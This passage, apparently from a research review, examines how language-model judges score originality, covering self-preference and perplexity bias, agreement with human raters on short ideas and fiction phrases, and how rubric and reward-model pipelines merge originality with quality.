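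Wataoka and colleagues tested six open-weight judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had chosen between two models' answers. For each judge, they grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. Most of the judges preferred the less surprising answer, and four did so more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, those four chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. Each judge's own text was, on average, more predictable to it, so a preference for predictable text would look like self-preference.

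These judges had to pick the better answer overall, and for that purpose a preference for expected text may do little harm. In an originality rating it would reward the opposite of what the score is supposed to measure. If each text expresses one idea, its improbability has two parts:

−ln P(text) = −ln P(idea) − ln P(wording | idea)

A rare idea makes an answer less probable, and so does awkward or unusual wording. An originality score should rise with the rarity of the idea and should not depend on the wording, but a judge that favours probable text marks an answer down for both.

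Detail can make an answer with a rare idea look familiar to such a judge, because perplexity is an average over all the tokens. Suppose an idea takes four tokens, each with a probability of 1/100, for a perplexity of 100. Adding 16 tokens of predictable explanation, each with a probability of 1/4, lowers the answer's perplexity to 7.6, although the idea is just as rare as before. Length, smooth wording and resemblance to model text could therefore all raise originality scores by lowering perplexity.

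Some evidence supports this account. Tutone and colleagues' judge, for instance, gave lower originality scores to stories with higher perplexity. But probability can't be the only cause of judges' preferences. *Fairness or Fluency? (2026)* reports correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference for an answer and its relative perplexity, which would account for 9% to 16% of the variation. When the difference in perplexity was the same, the judge was also more inclined to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference in their study.

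Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied self-preference where a computer can check the right verdict, for example whether a program passes a test. They looked only at failures and calculated

ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

On coding problems, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failures but only 1.9% of other models', a ratio of about 20, where 1 would mean no self-preference. Some of this gap exists because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. But the ratio was still between 5 and 12 when Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with each of three other strong models on tests that both had failed.

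They also had nine open-weight judges assess texts, and sorted the texts by perplexity. On coding problems, self-preference remained even in the quarter of texts with the lowest perplexity for each judge, where the ratio was 1.48. In the same quarter, the ratio was close to 1 on instructions with checkable requirements (0.94) and on medical conversations (1.03), as expected under the probability explanation, although most of these judges had shown little self-preference on those tasks to begin with. The coding results fit Panickssery and colleagues' account better, since the ratio was 1.88 for code that a judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for its own code that it did not recognise.

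Self-preference on coding problems also grew with length, perhaps because longer programs are harder to check. The ratio was 0.90, showing no self-preference, for the shortest quarter of the judges' own answers and 5.32 for the longest quarter. The trend was much weaker in medical conversations (0.96 to 1.10) and absent for the checkable instructions.

A model may also favour its own work because it makes the same mistake twice. If it misunderstands a problem and writes faulty code, it may misunderstand the problem again when it grades the code. Similarly, a model might suggest a Zen garden as a use for a shoe because it estimates that few people would think of one, then repeat that estimate when it rates the answer's originality. This would raise the scores of its own ideas even if they were short and plainly written. Applying this explanation to originality is only conjecture, since Pombal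 and colleagues didn't study creative tasks.

### Models rating their own ideas

*Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?* (Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues, 2025) found no self-preference on the Alternate Uses Task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each wrote 15 uses for each of five objects, making 300 in all. A third were common uses and a third were creative. For the last third, the researchers asked for highly creative uses with a detailed prompt and increasingly stern follow-ups. All four models then rated all the ideas for creativity, which the prompt defined as being both unexpected and feasible.

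When the judges scored 60 ideas at a time, Claude's ideas got the highest average, 3.15 out of 5, but this wasn't because Claude favoured them. The four judges' averages for Claude's ideas had a standard deviation of only 0.09, compared with 0.10 to 0.16 for the other three writers. Even if one judge had favoured its own ideas while the others agreed exactly, with standard deviations this small it could have raised their average by no more than about 0.2 to 0.4 points.

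The prompts asked for five-word ideas without adjectives, which left judges hardly any detail or style to favour. The result is compatible with the large drop in GPT-4o's scores for its own answers when Domanti and colleagues shortened them. It also counts against the conjecture that a model repeats its own misjudgments of rarity, unless all four models make the same ones. They might, because models wrote all the ideas, so the comparison could not detect a preference shared by the judges for machine ideas over human ones.

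The judges also put the three levels of creativity in the intended order, with correlations of at least 0.77. But that order came from the prompts rather than human ratings, and Al Rabeyah and colleagues averaged five ideas at a time before comparing. It is also fairly easy to tell that "Soundproofing model train wheels" is a less common use for a cotton swab than "Apply makeup".

Differences are also small for a related task. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning (2026)* compares how often a judge prefers its own family's feedback on stories with how often other judges prefer the same feedback. The difference was +3.8% for a Gemma judge, +2.6% for a Llama judge and −2.8% for a Qwen judge, which preferred its own family's feedback slightly less often than the other judges did. This comparison, too, cancels out any preference that all the judges share.

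The direction of bias also varies between judges in other fields. Of the 12 judges that Pombal and colleagues tested on medical conversations, six were significantly more lenient towards their own failures than towards those of unrelated models, four were significantly stricter, and two showed no clear difference. The reference verdicts came from a vote among five models, so they may also reflect preferences those models share.

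### Telling bias from better answers

A judge that scores its own answers highly may be right about them. Wataoka and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing the judge with people. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of cases where they preferred its answer (1,852 of 1,960), but in only 42.4% of cases where they preferred the other model's answer (118 of 278). The difference, 0.52, is GPT-4's bias score.

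However, a perfectly fair judge could get the same score. Suppose GPT-4's answer was better in 93.7% of the pairs, and people voted for the worse answer by mistake 7% of the time. People would then prefer GPT-4's answer 88% of the time, as they did in the data. Slightly more than half of the votes against GPT-4 would be mistakes, and a judge that always chose the better answer would disagree with all of those mistaken votes, giving it a bias score of 0.52. The 7% is an assumption, but it isn't a high error rate for choices between two chat answers.

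Uncertainty in the judge can also inflate measured self-preference. A judge that can't tell which answer is better has to guess, and a simple count records self-preference whenever it picks its own weaker answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated experiments from four well-known papers on self-preference and added control groups of matched outputs. Judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the results lost statistical significance. Some bias remained, but much less than the original papers had suggested.

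*Beyond the Surface (2025)* proposes subtracting a trusted "gold" score from the score a judge gives its own text. For originality, the gold score would have to come from people who rated originality in particular. If they rated general quality instead, a high originality score for a well-written but ordinary idea would look deserved. The judge's scores for other writers need the same subtraction, because the judge may be generous to everyone.

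For Domanti and colleagues' full answers, this puts GPT-4o's scores for its own answers 1.50 points above people's scores, and its scores for the students' answers about 0.69 points above. The extra 0.8 points could be self-preference, but something in the text is a likelier cause than authorship. CLAUS, which wrote none of the answers and whose scores vary much less, also scored GPT-4o's answers about one standard deviation above the average student's, roughly the same gap as in GPT-4o's scores.

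### Whether detail sways people too

Comparing a judge's scores with people's ratings can reveal the judge's elaboration bias only if people don't share it. If people also mistake detail for originality, a biased judge's scores could still closely match theirs.

Trained raters seem fairly resistant to length and polish. Domanti and colleagues' two raters gave GPT-4o's full answers an average of 1.99, hardly more than those of the less creative students. Tang and colleagues' human judges preferred the student pairs, although the ChatGPT answers tended to be longer. Tutone and colleagues' volunteers found the models' stories more elaborate than the human ones, but not significantly more original. However, the lay readers of the five-sentence stories found the models' longer ones more original, though the experts didn't. Experience with the task may make raters less likely to be impressed by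 detail.

In all of these comparisons, the ideas differ as well as the amount of detail. A direct test would show some people the full version of an idea and others only its core, which Domanti and colleagues' study did not do. When GPT-4o saw only the core ideas, it lowered its scores for its own answers by about 1.1 points more than its scores for the students' answers. If people did the same, the detail probably carried some real originality; if not, GPT-4o probably mistook detail for originality. The raters in such a test would have to use more of the scale, though. The two raters in this study gave GPT-4o's answers an average of 1.99, and the lowest possible score is 1, so they could not have lowered that average by 1.1 points.

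## Better agreement on short ideas and single phrases

Model judges agree with people about originality far better on single ideas than on whole stories. When judges rate uses for household objects or solutions to engineering problems, their originality scores correlate with people's at about 0.6 to 0.75. So judges can detect much of what people call original. These correlations don't show whether judges also separate originality from quality, because a judge can match people's originality ratings partly by rewarding another trait that correlates with them.

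### How close judges come to human raters

Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, checked a judge against people before relying on its scores. They used 139 answers to the Alternate Uses Task that people had written and two human raters had scored. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, gave separate ratings for originality, utility and surprise, with prompts that followed the human raters' instructions. These are the Spearman correlations:

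| Rating | Judge and the raters' average | Judge and a single rater | The two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Utility | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Surprise | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.84 |

Moon and colleagues calculate that the judge reaches about 95% of the human level for originality. They divide the first column by the third, which overstates the judge's performance because the average of two raters is less noisy than either rater alone. Using single raters in both comparisons gives 86% for originality, 74% for utility and 64% for surprise, so the judge still came closest to the human level on originality.

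The correlation of 0.50 that Lyu and colleagues found between six models' creativity ratings and people's looks low by comparison. The ideas came from 293 people, who proposed solutions to two workplace problems and ways to save water. But the three members of the human panel didn't agree closely with each other either. One member's ratings had a reliability of 0.45, so two members would correlate at about 0.45, while the average of all three had a reliability of 0.71. The models' expected correlation with a single member is therefore

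0.50 × √(0.45 / 0.71) = 0.40

By this estimate, the models agreed with a trained rater almost as well as another trained rater would have.

On engineering problems, model judges even agreed with trained raters more closely than newly recruited people did. In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) used undergraduates' solutions to problems such as helping people with learning impairments retain information. At least three raters with engineering training had scored each solution for originality, and the researchers combined those scores into a reference score. Then 72 people with science or engineering degrees and two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, rated some of the solutions. When they were given no examples, the people's ratings correlated with the reference at 0.44 and the models' at 0.60 and 0.67.

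About half of the people first saw three other solutions to the same problem, with originality scores of 1, 3 and 5. These examples hardly helped them (a correlation of 0.47) but raised the models' correlations to 0.74 and 0.76. All of these correlations are higher because Laverghetta and colleagues kept only problems whose solutions had received every score from 1 to 5, and a wide range of originality makes high correlations easier to reach.

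Showing language models rated examples did not help them judge the originality of short Persian literary texts. In *CLIN*, seven models and five graduate students rated 200 such texts, many of them a single sentence on one of five themes, such as love or longing. The models' originality scores correlated with the students' average at about 0.40. GPT-4.1 reached only 0.34 after seeing texts that people had rated high, medium and low, and in pilot tests examples generally lowered agreement. The students agreed so little with one another that the few ratings shown to the model may have been mostly noise.

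That disagreement also makes the judges look worse than they were. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the human ratings' reliability gives a rough estimate of how the judges would do against noise-free ratings:

| Texts | Observed correlation | Reliability of the human average | Estimated correlation without human noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for objects (originality) | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
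| Workplace and water-saving ideas (creativity) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Short Persian texts (originality) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

The reliability of 0.80 comes from applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the two raters' correlation of 0.67. The observed correlations range from 0.40 to 0.64, but the corrected ones range only from 0.59 to 0.71. Judges may therefore be about equally good at all three tasks.

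### Whether creativity means quality to a judge

Lyu and colleagues also asked the six models what makes a product creative. The models rated, from 1 to 7, the importance of 26 standards that people are known to use. Novelty standards, such as rarity and breakthrough, averaged 6.07. Enjoyment and artistry averaged 5.22, usefulness 4.13, and standards such as brand and fashion 2.83. Feasibility got only 3.35. These ratings are evidence against the view that judges simply treat creativity as general quality, because a model that did so should have rated feasibility and ease of use much higher.

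This evidence concerns the standards models report, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not apply the standards it states. Their results suggest some connection between stated and applied standards. GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 4 Fast each treated 20 of the 26 standards as important, and their ratings of the ideas correlated with people's at 0.52 and 0.49. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose standards centred more narrowly on novelty, treated 12 and 11 as important, and both had correlations of 0.41. Six models are too few to establish that broader standards cause better agreement, since the models differ in many other ways.

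If they do, choosing a judge by its agreement with people on creativity could be a mistake for anyone who wants an originality score. People's creativity ratings reflect usefulness, enjoyment and reputation as well as novelty. A judge that considers all of these will match people better than one that considers only novelty, but it will measure originality less accurately.

In one study, details outside the idea itself affected the models' creativity ratings less than people's. Lyu and colleagues described 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, either alone or with one added sentence about something like the brand's prestige or how fashionable the product was. The added sentence raised the ratings of 1,195 people by an average of 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.33 when it was about fashionability. The models' ratings rose by only 0.01, which could easily be chance.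 People seem to have shown a halo effect that the models did not, unless a product's reputation is properly part of its creativity.

This experiment tests invariance but not sensitivity, because none of the added sentences made the product itself more original. Lyu and colleagues also did not vary length or polish, which are more likely to mislead a judge than a remark about the brand. They asked only for a creativity rating of each idea, so there is no quality score to compare it with.

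### Separate scores for the same short texts

Moon and colleagues did ask for two scores, and their judge agreed with people fairly well on both originality and utility. A single merged score could still have produced that result if people's own ratings of the two were related. Suppose one score correlates with human originality at *a* and with human utility at *b*. This is possible only if the human ratings correlate with each other at

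r ≥ ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With *a* = 0.635 and *b* = 0.603, the limit is −0.23. Agreement at this level would therefore rule out a merged score only if the correlation between people's originality and utility ratings were more negative than that. Earlier research found a modest inverse relationship, which may or may not be strong enough.

The judge's scores in the main experiment are better evidence of separation. Moon and colleagues tested whether a model produces more varied ideas when it answers as several invented people, or personas. With a simple request for creative uses, the model's ideas averaged 2.72 for creativity and 4.30 for utility. With a more demanding prompt and a varied set of personas, creativity rose to 3.39 and utility fell to 3.38. A judge with one general impression of each idea would have moved both scores in the same direction. No human raters scored these machine-written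 ideas, though, so it isn't certain that both changes reflect real differences in the ideas.

For the Persian texts, the seven judges' ratings had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.40 for originality but only 0.07 for attractiveness (how well a text's wording, rhythm and imagery work together). Noise in the human ratings can't explain this gap, because they were about equally reliable for originality (0.395) and attractiveness (0.399).

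People's originality and attractiveness ratings correlated at 0.56. If the judges' originality scores were related to human attractiveness ratings only through human originality ratings, the correlation would be about 0.40 × 0.56 = 0.22, three times the 0.07 for the judges' attractiveness scores. The gap between 0.40 and 0.07 therefore doesn't prove that the judges separated originality from appeal.

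*CLIN* describes the human dimensions as related but not interchangeable. That is convincing for some pairs, such as creativity and elaboration, which correlated at only 0.25, but doubtful for originality and attractiveness. The originality ratings had a reliability of 0.395, so a second panel of five students would be expected to correlate with the first at about 0.40. The first panel's originality ratings correlated more strongly than that with its own attractiveness ratings. The true correlation between panels may be somewhat higher, because this form of reliability also counts differences in strictness between raters as error, but the students may well have had a halo effect of their own.

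Laverghetta and colleagues asked for ratings of originality and three of its facets: uncommonness (few people would suggest the solution), remoteness (it is far from everyday ideas) and cleverness (it shows insight or wit). In people's ratings, the correlations among originality and the three facets ranged from 0.45 to 0.67. The correlations in the models' ratings were higher even without examples. Giving the models examples made their originality scores more accurate, but it also raised some of these correlations to 0.99, so the facet scores added almost no information to the originality score.

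The prompt may partly explain the collapse. It asked for all four scores in one reply, with originality first, and the examples came with originality scores only, so a model could have worked out one number from the examples and repeated it for the facets. The result shows that better agreement with people on one score can come with worse separation between scores, which testing only the originality score would not have revealed. Because the collapse happened among parts of originality, it doesn't show that originality merged with quality.

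### Finding novel phrases in fiction

Researchers can also ask judges which parts of a text are original instead of how original the whole text is. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 26 professional writers read passages of about 400 words and judged whether selected phrases made sense on their own, fit their context, and were novel. Half of the passages in the main study came from fiction in *The New Yorker*, and the open models OLMo and OLMo-2 wrote the other half. A smaller follow-up added passages by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. The writers produced 8,618 annotations of 2,783 phrases.

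The writers seem to have judged novelty and fit largely separately. They marked 8% of all phrases as not fitting the context, and 5% of the phrases they had called novel. If the two judgments had been unrelated, both figures would have been about 8%, so the relationship looks rather weak, although Saakyan and colleagues conclude that fit is largely a precondition for novelty.

The researchers then gave the passages to five of the strongest models of 2025 and asked them to pick out the novel phrases, and separately the ones that didn't fit. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's picks that a writer had also marked) and recall (the share of the writers' phrases that the model found):

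F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5 had an F1 score of about 41 out of 100 for novel phrases, compared with 9.6 for phrases picked at random. For phrases that didn't fit, it scored about 13.5, compared with 2.3. If precision and recall are equal, these scores mean about two in five of the model's picks matched a writer's for novel phrases, and about one in seven did for phrases that didn't fit. The other models did about as well.

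Saakyan and colleagues therefore warn against using judges to find faults in writing. Relative to chance, though, GPT-5 did slightly better on faults (about six times the random score) than on novelty (about four times), so the low F1 may reflect the difficulty of the task as much as a particular weakness in recognising bad phrases.

A human reader might not be much better than the model at finding the novel phrases. The writers' agreement on novelty was 0.78 on a version of κ that treats yes and no as equally likely by chance, meaning they agreed about 89% of the time. But they marked only 7% of the phrases as novel, and two people who each marked 7% at random would agree 87% of the time. The writers evidently had quite different ideas of which phrases were novel, and the model had to match the marks of all three who had read the passage.

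GPT-5's choices were also related to other experts' preferences. Saakyan and colleagues used 450 comparisons in which expert writers had chosen between imitations of a famous author, one by a trained writer and one by a model. For each text, they calculated how many novel phrases GPT-5 found per word. Each increase of one standard deviation in a text's lead on this measure multiplied the odds that the experts preferred it by 1.88, enough to turn an even chance into 65%. The number of phrases that GPT-5 found ill-fitting made no difference to the experts' choices.

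This supports using the novelty count but doesn't show that it measures only novelty. The experts chose the text they preferred overall, so a judge that marked well-written phrases as novel would pass the same test. In another 450 comparisons, ordinary users chose between chat models' texts. The novelty count had a weaker effect there (odds ratio 1.24, just short of statistical significance), while ill-fitting phrases lowered the odds that a text was preferred (odds ratio 0.77). GPT-5's judgments of fit were therefore related to users' preferences but not to experts'.

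The same study shows why counting rare wording is a poor substitute for a judge. Saakyan and colleagues measured how rare each phrase was in the trillions of words used to train OLMo and OLMo-2. Rarer phrases were more likely to be judged creative, meaning novel, sensible and fitting. An increase of one standard deviation in rarity roughly doubled the odds. Yet in about 91% of the annotations in the rarest quarter, the writers did not judge the phrase creative. That share would be high in any group of phrases, because the writers called few phrases novel, but it still shows that rarity doesn't guarantee creativity.

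Creativity doesn't require rare wording either. A quarter of the creative phrases were more common than average. A writer praised one of these, a remark that someone is absent even when present, for what it showed about the narrator's relationship. GPT-5's phrase about a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs" was very rare, but a writer judged that it didn't fit. In the two OLMo models' passages, rarer phrases were less likely to fit their context, while in the human passages rarity made no difference. A score based on rarity would therefore reward some of the models' mistakes.

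GPT-5's novelty count had a slightly stronger relationship with expert preferences (1.88) than the Creativity Index, a measure based on rare word sequences (1.66). When the researchers put both measures in one statistical model, neither had a significant effect. GPT-5's advantage over the simpler measure is therefore small and uncertain on these texts.

### Why short answers might be easier

Short answers leave less room for polish. Someone who suggests using a tin can as a lantern has little chance to impress a judge with rhythm or imagery, so the score has to depend mostly on the idea. This is consistent with the poor agreement on stories and with the finding that detail raises originality scores even for suggested uses of a shoe.

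But length alone doesn't predict how well judges do. Judges agreed with people at least as well on engineering solutions as on uses for an object, though the solutions needed more explanation. The Persian texts were often one sentence long, but they had enough style for people to rate their attractiveness, and the judges got that rating almost entirely wrong. Saakyan and colleagues' phrases were short, but a model had to find them in 400 words of fiction.

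Moon and colleagues' second test seems to support the importance of length. The same Qwen judge rated the quality of 750 model-written responses to open-ended requests, and its scores correlated at only 0.16 with the average of about 25 human raters. When the researchers split the human raters into halves, the two halves' ratings correlated at 0.62, so noise in the human ratings was not the main problem. The responses were typically longer than those in the first test, but they also differed in being written by models, and the judge rated quality instead of originality. They were also much alike in quality: people gave more than half of them an average of 4 or 5 out of 5, and only four responses an average of 2 or less.

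Who wrote the answers may matter more. In three of the studies with good agreement (Moon et al., Lyu et al. and Laverghetta et al.), people wrote everything the judges were tested on. Judges might be able to compare human ideas but be misled by fluent machine text. The Persian texts allow a direct check, since GPT-3.5 wrote half of them. On average, the judges' originality scores correlated with people's at 0.396 for the human texts and 0.401 for the machine texts. Agreement on overall creativity was lower for the machine texts (0.20) than for the human texts (0.34).

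These correlations compare texts only with others from the same source, so they would stay the same if a judge added a point to the originality score of every machine text. The error would appear only when human and machine texts were mixed. When Domanti and colleagues tested OCSAI on such a mix, its agreement with people fell by more than half. Judges may therefore be fairly good at ranking ideas from one kind of author but poor at comparing people's ideas with those of models.

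Judges can do well on short ideas without training on human ratings. Laverghetta and colleagues' two judges had no such training and reached 0.60 and 0.67 without examples. Moon and colleagues' judge, also used without special training, reached 0.64. OCSAI and CLAUS did learn from human ratings, and Laverghetta and colleagues cite earlier work in which such scorers predicted people's ratings of new responses very accurately. OCSAI reached 0.59 for students' answers, but the judges without this training were tested on different answers and compared with different raters, so these figures can't establish which approach is better.

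Training isn't always enough, either. Saakyan and colleagues fine-tuned five models, training them further on 60% of the team's annotated data. All five were worse at finding novel phrases than the large reasoning models that were only prompted. One of the five was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the prompted judges. The annotations covered only about a hundred passages, far less data than OCSAI and CLAUS had, and the writers' disagreements gave the models an inconsistent target.

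A trained scorer's output also depends on what its raters rewarded. Saakyan and colleagues tried a reward model that other researchers had trained to prefer experts' edits of machine-written text to the unedited versions. Each additional point from this model went with 30% higher odds that a phrase in the passage was creative and 33% higher odds that a phrase fitted its context. The score was therefore related to creativity, but just as strongly to ordinary competence.

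In the tasks with the best agreement, everyone also answers the same question. A model's training data probably includes many uses for a tin can, so the model can roughly predict what most people would say. Lyu and colleagues' judges also saw 25 ideas at a time, which let them detect when several people had proposed the same thing. Batches also seem to have helped Sawicki and colleagues' judges, which did best when they assessed a few poems together. A judge that reads a single story written from an unfamiliar premise has no similar answers to compare it with.

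The Persian study offers some support for this explanation. *CLIN* proposes a simple originality measure that multiplies a text's perplexity by its distance in meaning from the average text on the same theme. This measure correlated with people's originality ratings at 0.45. On the human texts, it did not differ significantly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge overall. Perplexity alone was a poor guide to originality in Tutone and colleagues' stories, so the comparison with other texts on the theme may account for much of the correlation, but the combined figure doesn't show how much each part contributes.

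## How AI-feedback training merges originality with quality

A model trained on a judge's scores may not become more original, even if the judge scores originality accurately. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a model towards higher scores, uses a single number as the reward for each answer, so the developer has to combine the originality score with the scores for other qualities.

AI-feedback training can merge originality with quality in the wording of the rating scale, in an average of several scores, in a choice between two answers, or in a reward model that has only one output. Some pipelines leave originality out altogether.

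### Scales that combine originality with polish

*LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to rate science-fiction stories of about 300 words on five criteria, such as character depth and world-building. None of the five is originality, but all of them use a scale from 0 to 5 that mixes originality with quality. A 0 means strong signs of plagiarism or extremely poor writing, and a 5 means "highly creative, polished, and deeply integrated" work. The rough version of the moths story fits neither end of this scale. If it and the polished but clichéd stairs story both get a 3, nobody can tell from the scores that they have opposite strengths.

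Li and colleagues used the scale to evaluate stories, not to train a model, but their results give some idea of what it would reward. Of five writing models, GPT-4o scored highest on all five criteria. On three measures of how far the stories departed from about 1,000 classic science-fiction novels, it came third twice and last once. Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o, which was also the judge, favored its own stories. The scale may also have contributed, because polish could have made up for a lack of novelty. The three measures are imperfect tests of originality, since random text would also depart from the novels.

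Nine students rated one model's stories on the same scale, and their average scores correlated with the judge's at 0.61 to 0.69. But the students also had to combine originality and polish, so this agreement can't show whether the judge would rate the two separately if asked.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) used a rubric of this kind for training. Their judge scores an answer's emotional connection, intellectual contribution and composition. Novel ideas belong under intellectual contribution, but the rubric includes a note that ideas and elegant expression are "inseparable components of quality". A judge that follows this note will let good prose raise the score for ideas.

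Wording can also push the other way. Another of their rubrics, for plain narrative, puts authenticity above literary polish, but that may not have been enough to keep the prose plain. In the printed example, the trained model's narrator describes their own body as "a symphony of ache" during a trek through the Alps.

### The arithmetic of adding two scores

Suppose the judge gives two separate scores and the developer adds them. Let O and Q be the originality and quality scores, standardised so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let *r* be their correlation. The best straight-line prediction of O from Q is rQ, so O − rQ is the part that belongs to originality alone. The total can then be split into two uncorrelated parts:

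O + Q = (O − rQ) + (1 + r)Q

Their variances are 1 − r² and (1 + r)², which add up to 2(1 + r). The share that belongs to originality alone is therefore

(1 − r²) / (2(1 + r)) = (1 − r) / 2

By symmetry, quality alone has the same share, and the rest is common to both:

| Correlation between the scores | Originality alone | Quality alone | Common to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
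| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 0.93 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 93% |

Feuer and colleagues' judges exceeded 0.93 on most pairs of criteria, though originality was not among them.

Some of the remaining 3.5% is noise. If both scores have a reliability of 0.95 and their errors are unrelated, noise makes up about 69% of that 3.5%, and real differences in originality alone account for only 1.1% of the total's variance.

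Giving originality more weight doesn't help much when originality and quality scores have a correlation of 0.93. Even if the developer rewarded only the originality score, the quality score would still predict 86.5% of the variance in that score (0.93²).

Adding more criteria reduces originality's share further. With *k* equally weighted criteria that all correlate with one another at *r*, the share of any one criterion alone is

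(1 − r) / (k(1 + (k − 2)r))

For five criteria with a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 4%.

These figures don't show what the shared part of the two scores measures. If both scores mainly measured originality, adding them would do little harm. But length and polish affect originality scores, which makes it more likely that the shared part is mostly quality, at least for longer texts.

Adding the quality and originality scores can even favour originality, provided that the originality score responds to ideas. A fluent model that already gets a 5 for quality can then raise its total only by having better ideas. With the merging judge in the lighthouse example, the same model would have little room to raise its score.

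### UltraFeedback's four scores

*UltraFeedback*, an influential early dataset, has no originality score. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 255,864 answers from 17 models and had GPT-4 rate each one from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 saw four answers to the same instruction at once and had to explain its scores. To train a reward model, the researchers averaged each answer's four scores into one.

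An original idea could therefore raise the reward only if it led GPT-4 to rate the response higher for helpfulness or instruction-following. The four attributes are a sensible choice for factual questions, which made up part of the data. They are less suitable for story requests, because a competent but predictable story can score well on all four.

Cui and colleagues tried to separate style from quality by choosing models of different sizes from the same families, so that answers in a similar style would vary in quality. This makes it harder for a reward model to learn that one style is always better, but it can't correct GPT-4's scores if GPT-4 overrates polished answers.

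The separate scores seem to have helped even though they were averaged together. A reward model based on them matched human preferences an average of 71.0% of the time across four datasets, compared with 69.9% for a version based on a single overall rating from GPT-4. Cui and colleagues point out that GPT-4 gave the overall ratings one answer at a time, so part of the small difference may come from GPT-4 seeing several answers together when it gave the separate scores.

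### One winner, one output

In many pipelines, the judge only picks the better of two answers. Suppose it picks the one with the higher total for originality and quality, and the two scores are bell-shaped with correlation r. The more original answer then has the lower quality score in arccos(r)/π of all pairs. In half of those, the difference in originality is larger than the difference in quality, so the more original answer wins. The judge therefore picks a different answer than it would on quality alone in 25% of pairs when r is 0, 17% when r is 0.5 and 6% when r is 0.93.

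A reward model learns from these labels by giving each answer a number R, chosen so that

Pr(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

where σ again turns the difference into a probability. With only one number per answer, the reward model can't keep the reasons for a preference apart. The separating judge in the lighthouse example gave the polished stairs 2 for originality and 5 for quality, and the rough moths 5 and 2. Both add up to 7, so a reward model trained on the totals would learn that the two answers are equally good. The judge had told them apart perfectly.

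A pass mark loses even more information. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, trained a small Qwen model to write Chinese greetings for occasions such as the Spring Festival. Their evaluation rubric gives language and creativity a weight of 30% each, emotional resonance and cultural fit 15% each, and content 10%. Each score runs from 1 to 3, and a greeting passes if the weighted average is at least 2. A greeting with the lowest mark for creativity passes if it gets a 3 for language and a 2 for everything else:

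0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.0

Swapping the marks for creativity and language also gives 2.0, so a fluent but clichéd greeting and a clumsy but original one get the same label. A greeting with top marks on everything gets that label too.

In one version of the training, the reward came directly from a judge that returned only 0 or 1. On a balanced test set of 2,000 greetings, this judge accepted 97.7% of the good ones and about 27% of the bad ones. A greeting counted as good if users had often clicked on it and copied it, which is closer to popularity than to originality.

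### Rubric rewards for writing in 2025 and 2026

Recent pipelines often give the judge a list of criteria instead of asking for one overall impression. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual formula for turning the results into a reward:

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Here sₖ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *k* and 0 if it doesn't, and wₖ is the criterion's weight. The judge scores all the criteria in one call. If one of ten equally weighted criteria concerns originality, a stock plot lowers the score by 0.1, the same as failing any other criterion. Because sₖ is either 0 or 1, a brilliant idea gets no more credit than a slightly fresh one.

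Another model often determines whether originality is among the judging criteria. *UniCreative* (2026) has a model write five criteria for each request. Its guidance to that model for long fiction covers plot structure, characters, foreshadowing, atmosphere and pacing, but not originality. The guidance for poetry, slogans and other short forms includes "creative uniqueness", and the guidance for long non-fiction includes novel arguments. A model that follows this guidance closely may well leave originality out of the criteria for a novel.

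*R2-Write* (2026) has a model choose six to eight criteria, mostly from a list of 11 that includes creativity, clarity, depth and factual accuracy. The prompt recommends emphasising creativity for creative tasks. Without that emphasis, the formula for several criteria attributes about 2% of the variance in a sum of seven scores that correlate at 0.5 to the part of the creativity score not shared with the other six. *Writer-R1* (2026) also uses rubrics written by a model. The judge scores every item in order in a single reply, so earlier scores can affect later ones. The pipeline then combines the scores into one reward.

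Huang and colleagues keep the scores separate for longer. Their system, Rubicon, draws on more than 10,000 rubrics and first gives each answer a list of scores. They treat a weighted sum of these scores as only a starting point. Failing a critical criterion can cancel the whole reward, and further gains on one criterion can count for less once its score is high. The second rule could stop a model from getting ever more reward for polish. However, Huang and colleagues report no experiment that compares these methods with a simple sum or measures their effect on originality.

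They did find a conflict between creativity and following instructions. Training only on creativity and empathy rubrics lowered scores on two tests of instruction-following, IFEval and Collie, by about 6 points each. Training only on instruction-following rubrics lowered the score on a test of emotional intelligence by 2.2 points and, by their account, reduced creativity. They therefore trained in stages, starting with instruction-following. The conflict shows that a single mixed reward can push a model toward conflicting goals, though it isn't the same as a conflict between originality and good prose.

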